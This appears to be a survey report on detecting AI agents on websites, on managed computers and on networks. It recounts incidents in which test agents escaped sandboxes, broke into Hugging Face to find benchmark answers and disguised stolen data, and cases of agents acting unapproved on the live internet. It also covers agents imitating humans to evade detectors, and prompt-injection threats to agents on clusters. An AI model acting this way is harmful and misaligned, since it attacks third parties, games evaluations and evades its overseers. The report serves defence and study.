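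The researchers then withheld one model at a time and measured how often the classifier ranked a session from that model as more unfamiliar than one from a known model. Guessing would succeed half the time, and the classifier scored above about 60% for most models. But for Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when known, it did worse than guessing on three of the four sets of tasks. A detector's high score on familiar agents therefore does not show how well it will handle new ones.

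The number of people in a detector's test matters as much as the number of agents, because a website's operator needs to know how often the detector will flag a human by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of people, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 56, the number of students in the FP-Agent study, that chance is about 6%. A perfect result on all 56 students would not firmly rule out an error rate of one person in twenty, and a website where agents are rare needs a far lower rate.

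More sessions from the same people don't help much, since each person types similarly from one day to the next. Undergraduates also differ from the general public in age and in how they use computers. Kang and colleagues had all 30 of their participants use the same laptop so that the server wouldn't record their home IP addresses. This protected their privacy but removed the variety in computers and connections that a detector would have to handle in practice.

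Some of the evidence may also be specific to the test. Four of Kang and colleagues' six agents skipped the final exercise in all 30 runs, and the classifier's behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened. That helps to recognise those agents on that website, but a shop has no page that every human visits. To check that the classifier wasn't relying on the source of the traffic, the researchers removed features that might reveal the computer or network. The behavioural features alone were enough for it to remain perfect.

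Agents' behaviour also changes over time. In Wang and colleagues' study, none of the agents moved the pointer between clicks, and both ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome normally entered text without typing it out. Kang and colleagues later tested agents from the same two companies and found that they moved the pointer from one target to the next and typed each character. The products and versions were not identical, but a site using rules based on the first study would have missed this behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months.

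The same model can look different to a detector when it runs in different software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on agents built with one browser-control program and tested it on agents built with another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both programs brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A detector therefore needs fresh examples whenever the model or the software around it changes.

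### Agents that imitate people

The agents in these studies mostly ran with their ordinary settings, and their makers had little reason to imitate human movement. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tested FP-Agent's published classifier against an agent with software that imitates how people use a mouse and keyboard. The classifier labelled all 30 sessions with the imitation as human, and none of the sessions without it. The opening message of the connection didn't reveal the agent either, because the agent was using the type of browser it claimed to use.

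Choudhary and colleagues' detector, by contrast, caught every agent session, even when the agent replayed mouse movements recorded from real people. In all of the tests, the agent controlled the browser through the same automation tool, which left out some of the signals that a physical mouse produces. The researchers point out that the detector was recognising the tool, and they did not test other ways of producing input. The two results are compatible, because copying human movement isn't enough if the tool leaves traces, but an agent without those traces can pass.

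Defenders can adapt too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random pauses between an agent's actions, their classifier's scores dropped sharply. After they retrained it on sessions with pauses, it largely recovered by relying more on the agent's actions than on their timing. Retraining works only if the defender has labelled examples of the new disguise, which websites rarely get from the people trying to deceive them.

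It may still be worth making it expensive for agents to imitate people. Lee and Elmore argue that behaving like a person over many pages is harder than passing a single check, and Fayolle and colleagues note that agents already cost more to run than simple scrapers. Higher costs could discourage someone who wants to copy a million product pages, but they matter much less to a thief who needs one successful login to a valuable account. Detection therefore works best on agents that aren't hiding, which are often the ones ordinary customers use.

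### Privacy and people who don't use a mouse

The traits that distinguish agents from people also distinguish people from one another. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which browsing behaviour removed 78–85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a new session. An online shop that records typing rhythm to detect agents could use the same data to recognise a customer who has logged out or deleted her cookies. The shop can reduce this risk by recording when keys are pressed but not which ones, deleting the raw data quickly and not using it for advertising.

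Fingerprinting can also put the agent's user at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile website could work out which model is visiting and choose hidden instructions known to work against it, while showing everyone else a harmless page. The site could also give an expensive model pages designed to make it reason at length, which the user would pay for. The fingerprinting script can look much like one a shop uses to detect bots.

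False positives are likely to be more common among people who use assistive technology or navigate by keyboard. Choudhary and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on missing mouse movements and scroll-wheel signals, which would also be missing for someone who uses only a keyboard. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, as some agents do, and a screen reader may move straight from one button to the next. The human behaviour used to train the detectors also came mainly from people using a mouse. None of these studies reports how often its detectors mistake people who use assistive technology for agents.

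A CAPTCHA is a poor remedy when a detector mistakes a blind customer for an agent, because she may be unable to solve a visual puzzle that some agents can. A website's operator can ask its detection supplier for error rates among users of assistive technology, and test the system with some of those users before blocking anyone. It can also let a flagged customer confirm a purchase through a message to her phone or email address. The confirmation shows that someone with access to her phone or email approves the order, which is often what the shop needs to know, though it doesn't prove that she is doing the clicking.

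## Detecting agents on an organisation's own computers

A company that manages its employees' laptops, or a university that runs a cluster, can examine the software on those machines directly, whereas a website has to infer a visitor's software from the outside. The organisation may want to find agents that nobody approved, or to identify which commands run under a user's name came from an agent.

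### What the owner of a computer can see

An operating system keeps a list of running programs, called processes. For each process, it records the user, the command that started it and the process that launched it, called its parent. If Claude Code opens a command shell and the shell runs a test, the test's parent is the shell and its grandparent is Claude Code. The system also records which process holds each network connection. The owner of a laptop can therefore see that a process is connected to a language model and has also started a shell, while a website's operator can see only the site's end of one connection.

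Some evidence remains after an agent stops. Agents leave configuration files in the user's home directory, installers register the programs they add, and Windows keeps a history of programs that ran recently. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, November 2026) divides the evidence into six layers: software identity, running processes, network connections, installation, configuration and history.

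On Canale's workstation, Claude Code left traces in all six layers. A short Python script that imitated an agent left traces in only two, by connecting to Anthropic's model service and starting a shell. It ran as python.exe, which also runs many scripts unrelated to AI. An inventory of installed products would miss this script.

### Unapproved agents at work

Employees have long used software without their IT department's approval, a practice known as shadow IT. In the 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted breaking their organisation's AI policies, 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI. Canale and Soulis also cite the security company Snyk, which estimates that security teams are aware of roughly a third of the AI in their organisations. Snyk based this estimate on customers of its own discovery service.

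Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make shadow IT grow much faster. An employee can have an agent build a tool cheaply, the agent can install software with the employee's privileges, and some of the resulting tools may be agents themselves. Their model describes the number of unapproved tools, *X*, from one month *t* to the next:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

Here δ is the share of tools that the organisation retires or people abandon each month, and φ is the share of tools that are agentic. Each agentic tool creates σ new tools a month, and each of the *A* employees using unapproved agents creates ρ. The total number of tools eventually levels off if σφ is smaller than δ, and grows exponentially if σφ is larger. For example, if σφ is 10% and δ is 5%, the number of tools doubles in about 14 months even if employees stop creating them.

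An organisation can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found, so the model is a reason to look for undiscovered tools. The model isn't a forecast, because exponential growth follows directly from its assumptions and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. A real organisation would also run into limits, such as its computing budget.

### Behavioural twins

An organisation can look for home-made agents by their behaviour, as security software does with unfamiliar malware. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but ordinary development tools do this too. For example, npm install, which adds packages to a JavaScript project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run scripts in a shell.

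Canale and Soulis make a formal argument about this problem. They divide what a detector can observe about a program *p* into behaviour, β(*p*), and identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes which kinds of process start which others, and how many connections the program makes and when. Identity includes the names of the software, its publisher and the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same β but different ι.

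Suppose an agent contacts a language model and sends commands to a shell, and a harmless script is identical except that it contacts PyPI, a public index of Python packages, instead of the model. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both programs the same answer, so it either flags the harmless script or misses the agent.

The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so its practical importance depends on how common such near-twins are. They are probably common on a developer's computer, where editors and build tools start shells all day. On an accountant's laptop, the same behaviour might be unusual enough to investigate.

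The argument also doesn't rule out all behavioural detection. Language models usually stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent may run a command immediately after an answer ends. A detector might use these patterns to separate an agent from ordinary automation, but Canale and Soulis tested only simpler rules.

### How Agent Detector works

Their own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity. It is an open-source tool for Windows that scans each laptop every hour, using a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for language-model services. A scan has four main steps:

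1. List the running processes and their network connections.
2. Match the remote addresses to services in the catalogue.
3. Check whether any process that uses a language model has also started a shell or script interpreter, directly or through another process.
4. Add evidence from installed software, configuration files and program history, and report each tool with a level of confidence.

The second step is difficult because many providers use a content delivery network (CDN), which relays traffic for unrelated services from shared addresses. Agent Detector therefore checks the DNS cache, a temporary record of the names the computer has looked up and the addresses it received. Anthropic publishes addresses used only for its model service, so connections to them can be recognised without the cache.

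A connection to one of these dedicated addresses is enough for a medium-confidence finding. A connection through a shared CDN gives only low confidence unless the process has also started a shell. The program ignores browser connections, which it leaves to the organisation's web filters. It never reads prompts or file contents.

### The test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis tested 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads on a single laptop, running each five times. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. No model returned a response, but the connections and processes resembled those of a working agent.

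The components were AI software that can't act as an agent by itself, such as a program that queries a model but has no tools. Three of the benign workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' scripts against services unrelated to AI. The others included installing packages and building software.

For comparison, the researchers used a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other applied the same test to every program. The table counts what each method flagged in most of the five runs.

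| Method | Agents, out of 12 | Twins, out of 3 | Other benign workloads, out of 6 | AI components, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for all programs | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged every twin and npm install. They missed an agent that used a model running on the same computer and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Outside the prepared tests, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

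Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it detects agents. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and in a second set of runs, with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on five of these cases, so its results on those five don't show how well it would handle new ones.

Nine benign workloads are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, as were the 56 students in the FP-Agent study. The test does clearly show that a detector can use the remote service's identity to tell an agent from its twin, provided it can find out what that service is.

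### What an hourly scan misses

The scans in the main test began seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was easiest to find. Canale and Soulis also scanned at random intervals for an agent that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed each connection five seconds after the call. Of these 40 scans, 15 detected the agent.

How much this matters depends on how long the agent runs. If eight hourly scans each had the same independent chance of finding it, at least one would find it about 98% of the time. But an agent that runs for only twenty minutes has about one chance in eight of being found, since the hourly scan probably won't fall within that period.

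Agent Detector can also miss providers behind a CDN, because their names soon drop out of the DNS cache. In a second experiment, agents using four such providers kept their connections open for six minutes. Agent Detector recognised the provider in 168 of 288 scans, but never after 295 seconds. OpenAI's name disappeared within a minute. An hourly scan could therefore miss an agent that keeps one connection open for the whole hour.

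Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and one that reached its model through an unknown relay, a server that forwards requests under another name. It couldn't find an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that Windows runs as a virtual machine, because the Windows process list doesn't include programs running in WSL 2.

Continuous monitoring would solve part of this problem. Microsoft's Sysmon, for example, can record process starts, connections and DNS lookups as they happen, so it could catch the five-second agent. But it produces much more data and doesn't cover configuration files or installed software. The catalogue also needs regular updates. During their work, Canale and Soulis found that another GitHub Copilot product had started using a folder they had treated as evidence of Copilot's command-line agent.

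### Why the program informs users instead of blocking agents

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the user's tools and gives a link to the organisation's AI policy. The user must tick a box to close the window, which reappears after every scan that still finds the agent.

Canale and Soulis give three reasons for the detector not to block agents. An organisation that blocks the agents it can see may push employees towards personal devices and other places it can't see. Most users mean well and may not know the policy or the approved alternatives. Finally, organisations already have tools that block programs and websites, and these tools can use the detector's findings.

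Informing people also makes false positives less disruptive, since they interrupt a developer but don't stop her build. But the notice may not work for long, because users who click through familiar permission prompts may do the same with an hourly warning. Canale and Soulis recommend measuring how often it should appear. They haven't tested it on a workforce, so there is no evidence that it changes what people do.

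The recorded acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone read the notice. Any process running under the user's account can write the same record, including, in principle, the agent that the notice warns about.

### Tracing commands by their ancestors

An organisation that knows its users run agents may want to separate the agents' work from the users' own. Zheng and colleagues did this on Harvard's research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs.

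They labelled each process on the login nodes by its ancestors. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program, such as Claude Code, and as a human's if it descended from an interactive terminal shell with no agent above it. They excluded everything else. They recorded all processes every five minutes and checked those linked to terminals or known agents five times a second.

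Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of observed users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. They also used 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of graphics-processor time. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, 20.8 times the human median of 0.17.

Agents also worked in smaller steps. They ran head, which displays the beginning of a file, 176 times per 100 jobs submitted, compared with about four times for humans. Humans opened interactive text editors such as vim 3.5 times per 100 jobs, while agents almost never did. After submitting a job and making changes, agents took a median of 16 minutes to submit the next one, compared with 30 minutes for humans.

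These differences don't all come from the agents. Researchers who adopt agents may already have had more computing to do, and may still submit some jobs by hand. The 55.8% therefore describes the activity of people who use agents, not the amount of work that agents added.

A high command rate doesn't reliably identify an agent either, because an ordinary script that checks the job queue in a tight loop can issue commands just as fast. A command's process ancestry is more informative, but the ancestry rule depends on a list of known agents, so if a researcher starts her own Python agent from a terminal, the rule classifies its commands as human.

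The link between an agent and its commands can also disappear on a single machine. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their tests, and at first Agent Detector correctly traced one of the test programs to that agent. They then started each test through a small launcher that exited immediately, which left the test programs with no ancestor process still running.

### An agent on a laptop that works on the cluster

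Zheng and colleagues don't discuss agents that reach the cluster from another computer, so what follows is an inference from their labelling rule. Suppose a researcher runs Claude Code on her laptop and asks it to work on the cluster through SSH, the usual program for remote logins. Claude Code appears in the laptop's process list. On the cluster, the SSH server starts a shell that runs the commands, so the commands' only ancestor processes there are the shell and the SSH server.

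If the agent opens an interactive terminal, the rule labels its commands "human". If it sends each command separately, SSH normally doesn't create a terminal, so the rule excludes the commands. Neither case produces the label "agent", but the result would be different if the researcher's software installed and ran a recognised agent on the login node.

A researcher who used agents only from her laptop would therefore be counted as someone who doesn't use them, so the 19.5% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Some of her agent's commands might also be recorded as human and raise the human rate, in which case the true difference would be larger than 20.8 times. The study can't show how many people use agents from their laptops.

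An organisation that manages both the laptop and the cluster could combine their records. The laptop's records would show Claude Code starting SSH, and the cluster's would show a login at the same time, followed by a series of commands. A university usually can't do this if the researcher owns the laptop.

### Network tools that label traffic

Some companies send all their employees' internet traffic through a gateway, a service that can inspect and filter it. Microsoft's gateway, Global Secure Access, can apply different rules to agents and people. According to Microsoft's *How to configure Global Secure Access web content filtering*, an administrator can block agents from social networks while employees continue to use them. Another rule can let agents read an internal website but stop them from changing or deleting anything.

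A Microsoft program on each device sends the gateway information about the process behind each request. The gateway uses this information to assign a label, because it doesn't recognise agents from the network traffic alone. Offices that connect without the program on their devices can't use the labels. For encrypted websites, the organisation must also let the gateway decrypt the traffic.

The labels were originally Agent, Browser, Application and Unknown. In July 2026, Microsoft replaced the last three with "Non-agent", as *Configure Web Content Filtering* (2026) shows on Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft stated in August that a related filter, which inspects files and text, counts any traffic not classified as agent traffic as "User" traffic, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Network Content Filtering*.

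"User" is therefore a default label and doesn't establish that a person acted. An agent that the software fails to recognise gets the same label as an employee. With the old "Unknown" label, an administrator could at least see that the source was uncertain. Microsoft has since replaced this "Source type" setting with one called "Session type", as Daily.Entra.News' *Configure Custom Headers* records, so anyone reading old logs needs to know which definition applied at the time.

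Microsoft also offers ways to list the agents in an organisation. Global Secure Access can link an agent's traffic to a user, device and process. Microsoft calls an agent "managed" if the organisation has registered it with Microsoft's identity service, and "shadow" if it hasn't. An agent that a manager approved but nobody registered could therefore still appear as shadow.

Microsoft's security software, Defender, checks devices for a specific list of products, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent. If an employee runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device, the inventory shows a single entry. This helps an organisation find out who uses Claude Code, but it doesn't show which session deleted a file.

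Organisations can also route agent traffic separately. Microsoft has a setting that sends web traffic from local agents through its gateway while another company's service handles ordinary browsing. Daily.Entra.News' *How to manage the Internet Access profile* (2026) shows that the setting works only on Windows and Mac computers. It also depends on recognising the agent, so traffic from an unrecognised agent would presumably go through the other company's service.

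Cloudflare's gateway detects agent connections by protocol rather than by product. Many agents connect to tools such as databases and ticketing systems using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Gerstenhaber and Johnson's *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* explains that the gateway looks for a header that gives the protocol's version, so it can find an agent's connection to a tool that no administrator has listed.

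The header is strong evidence of MCP, but traffic without it may still be MCP, because older or non-standard software may not send it. The gateway also can't detect calls to tools that run on the same computer as the agent, since those calls never reach the network. An agent that only runs shell commands may not use MCP.

### What stays invisible

An organisation that owns the computer can link activity to a particular program, its parent process and a user account. That evidence is strongest for a known agent on a managed laptop, and weaker when part of the work happens somewhere the organisation can't inspect.

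| Where the agent runs | What the organisation can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Known coding agent on a managed laptop | The program, its commands and its connections | Whether the user reviewed the commands |
| Home-made script on a managed laptop | Its connection and any shell it starts, while it runs | Most evidence that it was an agent, once it stops |
| Extension in a managed browser | That someone installed it | Which clicks the agent made |
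| Virtual machine on a managed laptop | The virtual machine | The agent's own processes |
| Personal laptop logged in to a cluster | The login and the commands that arrive | The agent that chose the commands |
| Provider's cloud | Requests to the organisation's own systems | The agent's processes and other activity |

Agents that run as browser extensions are hard to detect even on a managed computer. The browser is a legitimate program that makes the network connections itself, and Agent Detector ignores them. The organisation can forbid or remove the extension, but the process list doesn't show whether the employee or her agent clicked a particular button.

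Someone who wants to hide an agent can, for example, use a virtual machine or an unknown relay. A user with administrator rights can also switch off the scan. Canale and Soulis recommend removing those rights and raising an alert when a laptop sends no scan results for more than a day. An employee who runs the agent on a personal computer avoids both measures.

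## When an agent looks like an attacker

An organisation can recognise an AI agent on its own computers without knowing whose it is. For about a week in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, didn't know whose agent had broken into its servers. The operator (the organisation running the agent) turned out to be OpenAI.

### What Hugging Face noticed

The agent got in through the software that processes datasets people upload to the site. It ran commands on one server, collected access keys there and used them to reach other servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agent went from access to a single server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Most of this happened over a weekend.

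Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of them. Detection took longer than it should have. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, notes that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority for anyone to connect them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

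The security team ended the intrusion on Monday 13 July by cutting off network access. It then reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The recovered actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days. For the first two days, the agent mostly prepared on other people's systems. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that it spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

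The recovered actions average fewer than three a minute, no faster than the ordinary coding agents on Harvard's research cluster. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but speed alone probably wouldn't have marked this agent as an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of its actions failed. An agent can tolerate thousands of failures because it can quickly try something else.

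Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that it didn't know which language model the system used. The company had already reported the incident to law enforcement.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through an internal server that supplied software packages. Both companies concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

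### The dispute over when OpenAI knew

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Others said the two companies didn't communicate about the hack until around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

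OpenAI's technical report conflicts with the Reuters account on at least one point. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At that stage, neither company seems to have suspected OpenAI's agents.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents had broken into its internal systems. The next day they found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the keys because an intruder had taken them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

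OpenAI's staff discovered the break-in to their own systems, but they needed information from Hugging Face to connect it with the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found earlier signs, which raises the question of whether the company should have known sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something probing the test network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages, and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator access to the same server. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

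OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. So OpenAI knew by early July that its agents were attacking its own systems, but there is no evidence that it knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

### What "an AI agent" did and didn't tell the defenders

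Recognising that it was dealing with an agent helped Hugging Face plan its response. The logs had more than 17,000 entries, too many for people to read quickly enough, so the company used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen keys and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days. According to noze, the agent had disguised much of its data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. The company needed the rest to know which keys to replace.

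The first models Hugging Face tried for this work, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of it. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

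Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an agent, but not who was running it. In its disclosure, it suggested that the agent used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the company that made the models was running them itself. Hugging Face also noticed that the agent seemed to be built on security research software. This turned out to be a good clue, but it couldn't have shown that a legitimate laboratory was responsible, because criminals can use such software too.

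The network address was misleading as well. The agents launched the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. Modal's own platform was not compromised, although Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) describes this as a second hack of an outside firm. A complaint from Hugging Face to the owner of the address would have reached Modal and then Modal's customer, who was another victim. The agents also passed commands and results through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face, so much of their traffic went to addresses with a good reputation.

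Hugging Face and OpenAI had both found the same stolen keys and the same account on a third company's service. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, though it isn't clear whether anyone there had recognised it as OpenAI's before the companies compared notes. This evidence finally identified OpenAI, and none of it depended on how AI agents behave. Much of the record of what the agents did came from the hijacked Modal application, where Hugging Face recovered some of their logs while stopping the attack.

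The agents' purpose was also unclear at first. They collected keys, read internal data and gained the ability to change source code, which a spy or an extortionist might also do. The choice of files made more sense once Hugging Face knew about ExploitGym, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with that benchmark or a similar one. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that whenever the agent tried a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without running it. This fits an agent that was looking for answers and not trying to cause damage. But a careful intruder might do the same to avoid attention, so it would have been weak evidence during the attack.

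Identifying the operator didn't settle who was legally responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A court would probably look for a person behind the agents who intended the access, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Amazon case, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have directed them to Hugging Face. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, according to Axios.

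### The AI Security Institute's tests

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In August, the institute reported that it had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 involving GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its safeguards switched off. Its summary describes a single exercise, while the technical paper quoted in Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, counts the same 122 attempts across two exercises.

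The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone. They took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute's security monitoring detected them on the morning of 28 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, and staff contained the incident within about an hour, but some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

The 8% figure comes from a test in which the institute gave agents a hacking task and deliberately allowed them to use the internet, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is on sale in the form tested, and that the institute urged caution in interpreting the results. The 17 actions by one model and 2 by the other don't show which is more likely to misbehave unless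 we account for how many runs each had.

Anthropic has disclosed similar cases in which its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Willison mentions one "embarrassing cyber incident" at the company in late July. An organisation attacked by an agent therefore has to consider that the operator might be an AI company or a government safety institute that doesn't yet know what its agent is doing.

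### Hijacked agents with valid credentials

In the Hugging Face case, the defenders could be sure that the activity was unauthorised. When an agent has been hijacked, defenders may not know whether its activity is unauthorised, because it uses an account that has permission to be on the system.

Text written by someone else can change what an agent does. In OpenAI's tests, some agents left notes on the package server, and OpenAI found that these notes led other agents away from their assigned task. Nobody had planted the notes to take control of an agent, but an attacker could plant notes for that purpose. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) examines this threat on supercomputers.

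Suppose a researcher belongs to two projects, A and B, and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's log, where an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent follows the instructions, opens project B's private data and sends it to someone outside. The researcher's account is allowed to read both projects, so the cluster's records show only a user opening her own files, even though the agent went beyond the task she gave it.

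In Li's threat model, the user started the agent for a legitimate purpose, and the attacker has no administrator access, hasn't stolen any passwords and hasn't tampered with the language model. The attacker can only influence something the agent will read or receive, such as a results file, a job's output, a tool's description, a shared temporary folder or a message from another agent. Some of these are particularly hard to avoid on a supercomputer. An agent that repairs failed jobs has to read error messages, and a malicious file can sit in shared storage for weeks before an agent opens it.

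The usual security controls don't cover this case. A login check identifies the user, file permissions determine what her account may open, and the scheduler records how much computing time the account used. None of these controls has information about the task, so they can't show whether the user wanted the agent to open a particular file. Even a complete log of the agent's actions doesn't show whether an action came from the user's request or the attacker's text, unless the agent's software also records where each instruction came from.

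Network monitoring has a similar gap. An agent regularly sends text to its language model over an encrypted connection, and the cluster has to allow this for the agent to work. A hijacked agent can include stolen data in one of these messages.

Li's paper describes the problem but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. It proposes a benchmark, TaskBound, to test whether agents complete their tasks, whether hostile text redirects them and whether defences make them less useful.

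### Checking an agent's behaviour against its task

If the missing information is what the user asked for, one solution is to write it down in a form that a computer can check. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, present a system called AEGIS that does this on a cluster. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the system creates a profile of what the task requires. The profile lists the folders, network addresses and tools that the agent may use, and limits how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from a description of the task. AEGIS then ties the profile to the agent's job in the scheduler.
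2. A monitoring program on each compute node records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, the connections it makes and the amount of data it transfers. It does this inside the operating system, so it doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions.
3. Every second, the monitor sends a signed record to a central server, which compares it with the profile. The server also looks for links between agents, such as one agent reading a file that another has just written.
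4. If the agent has gone outside its profile, AEGIS responds according to how serious the violation is. It can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend the job, or end it and cancel the agent's credentials.

For the researcher in the example, the profile would list project A's folders but not project B's. AEGIS would then report the agent as soon as it checked the record showing that the agent had opened project B's data, even though the researcher herself is allowed to open it at any time.

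Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on one computer, repeating each three times. AEGIS detected every attack, typically after about half a second. The delay was mostly because the test started the attacks halfway through a one-second reporting period.

| Attack | Source of the hostile instructions | What AEGIS noticed | Data sent out before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | A file in shared project storage | A forbidden folder and an unapproved network address | 68 bytes |
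| Shared computer | Temporary storage that another user's job could write to | An unapproved network address | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | The output of a tool the agent used | Access to a sensitive file and an attempt to send data out | 519 bytes |
| Several agents | Agents that passed data to one another through a shared folder | A forbidden folder, and one agent reading what another had written | 503 bytes |

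In a simulation of the same attacks, conventional methods did worse. Software that looked for leaks of sensitive data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. A system that looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately caught none.

A further experiment shows how closely AEGIS was fitted to these attacks. The researchers switched off four of its specialised checks one at a time, and each time it missed exactly one of the four attacks, so its detection rate fell to 75%. One of these checks, which looks for the wording of known attacks, is off by default. When the researchers kept only the rules about folders, AEGIS missed all four attacks. A real attacker who used a different method might get past every check.

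AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but that is a very small test. If it wrongly flagged one harmless action in a hundred, and the errors were independent, it would still have about a 66% chance of flagging none of the 42. At the median pace of the agents on Harvard's cluster, 42 commands take about twelve minutes, so the same error rate would produce a false alarm roughly every half hour for each working agent. Some of those alarms might suspend a researcher's job.

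### What AEGIS can't decide

AEGIS is only as good as the profile. If a profile doesn't restrict an action that it should, the agent can take that action without breaking a rule. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review security-critical profiles, including those written by a language model.

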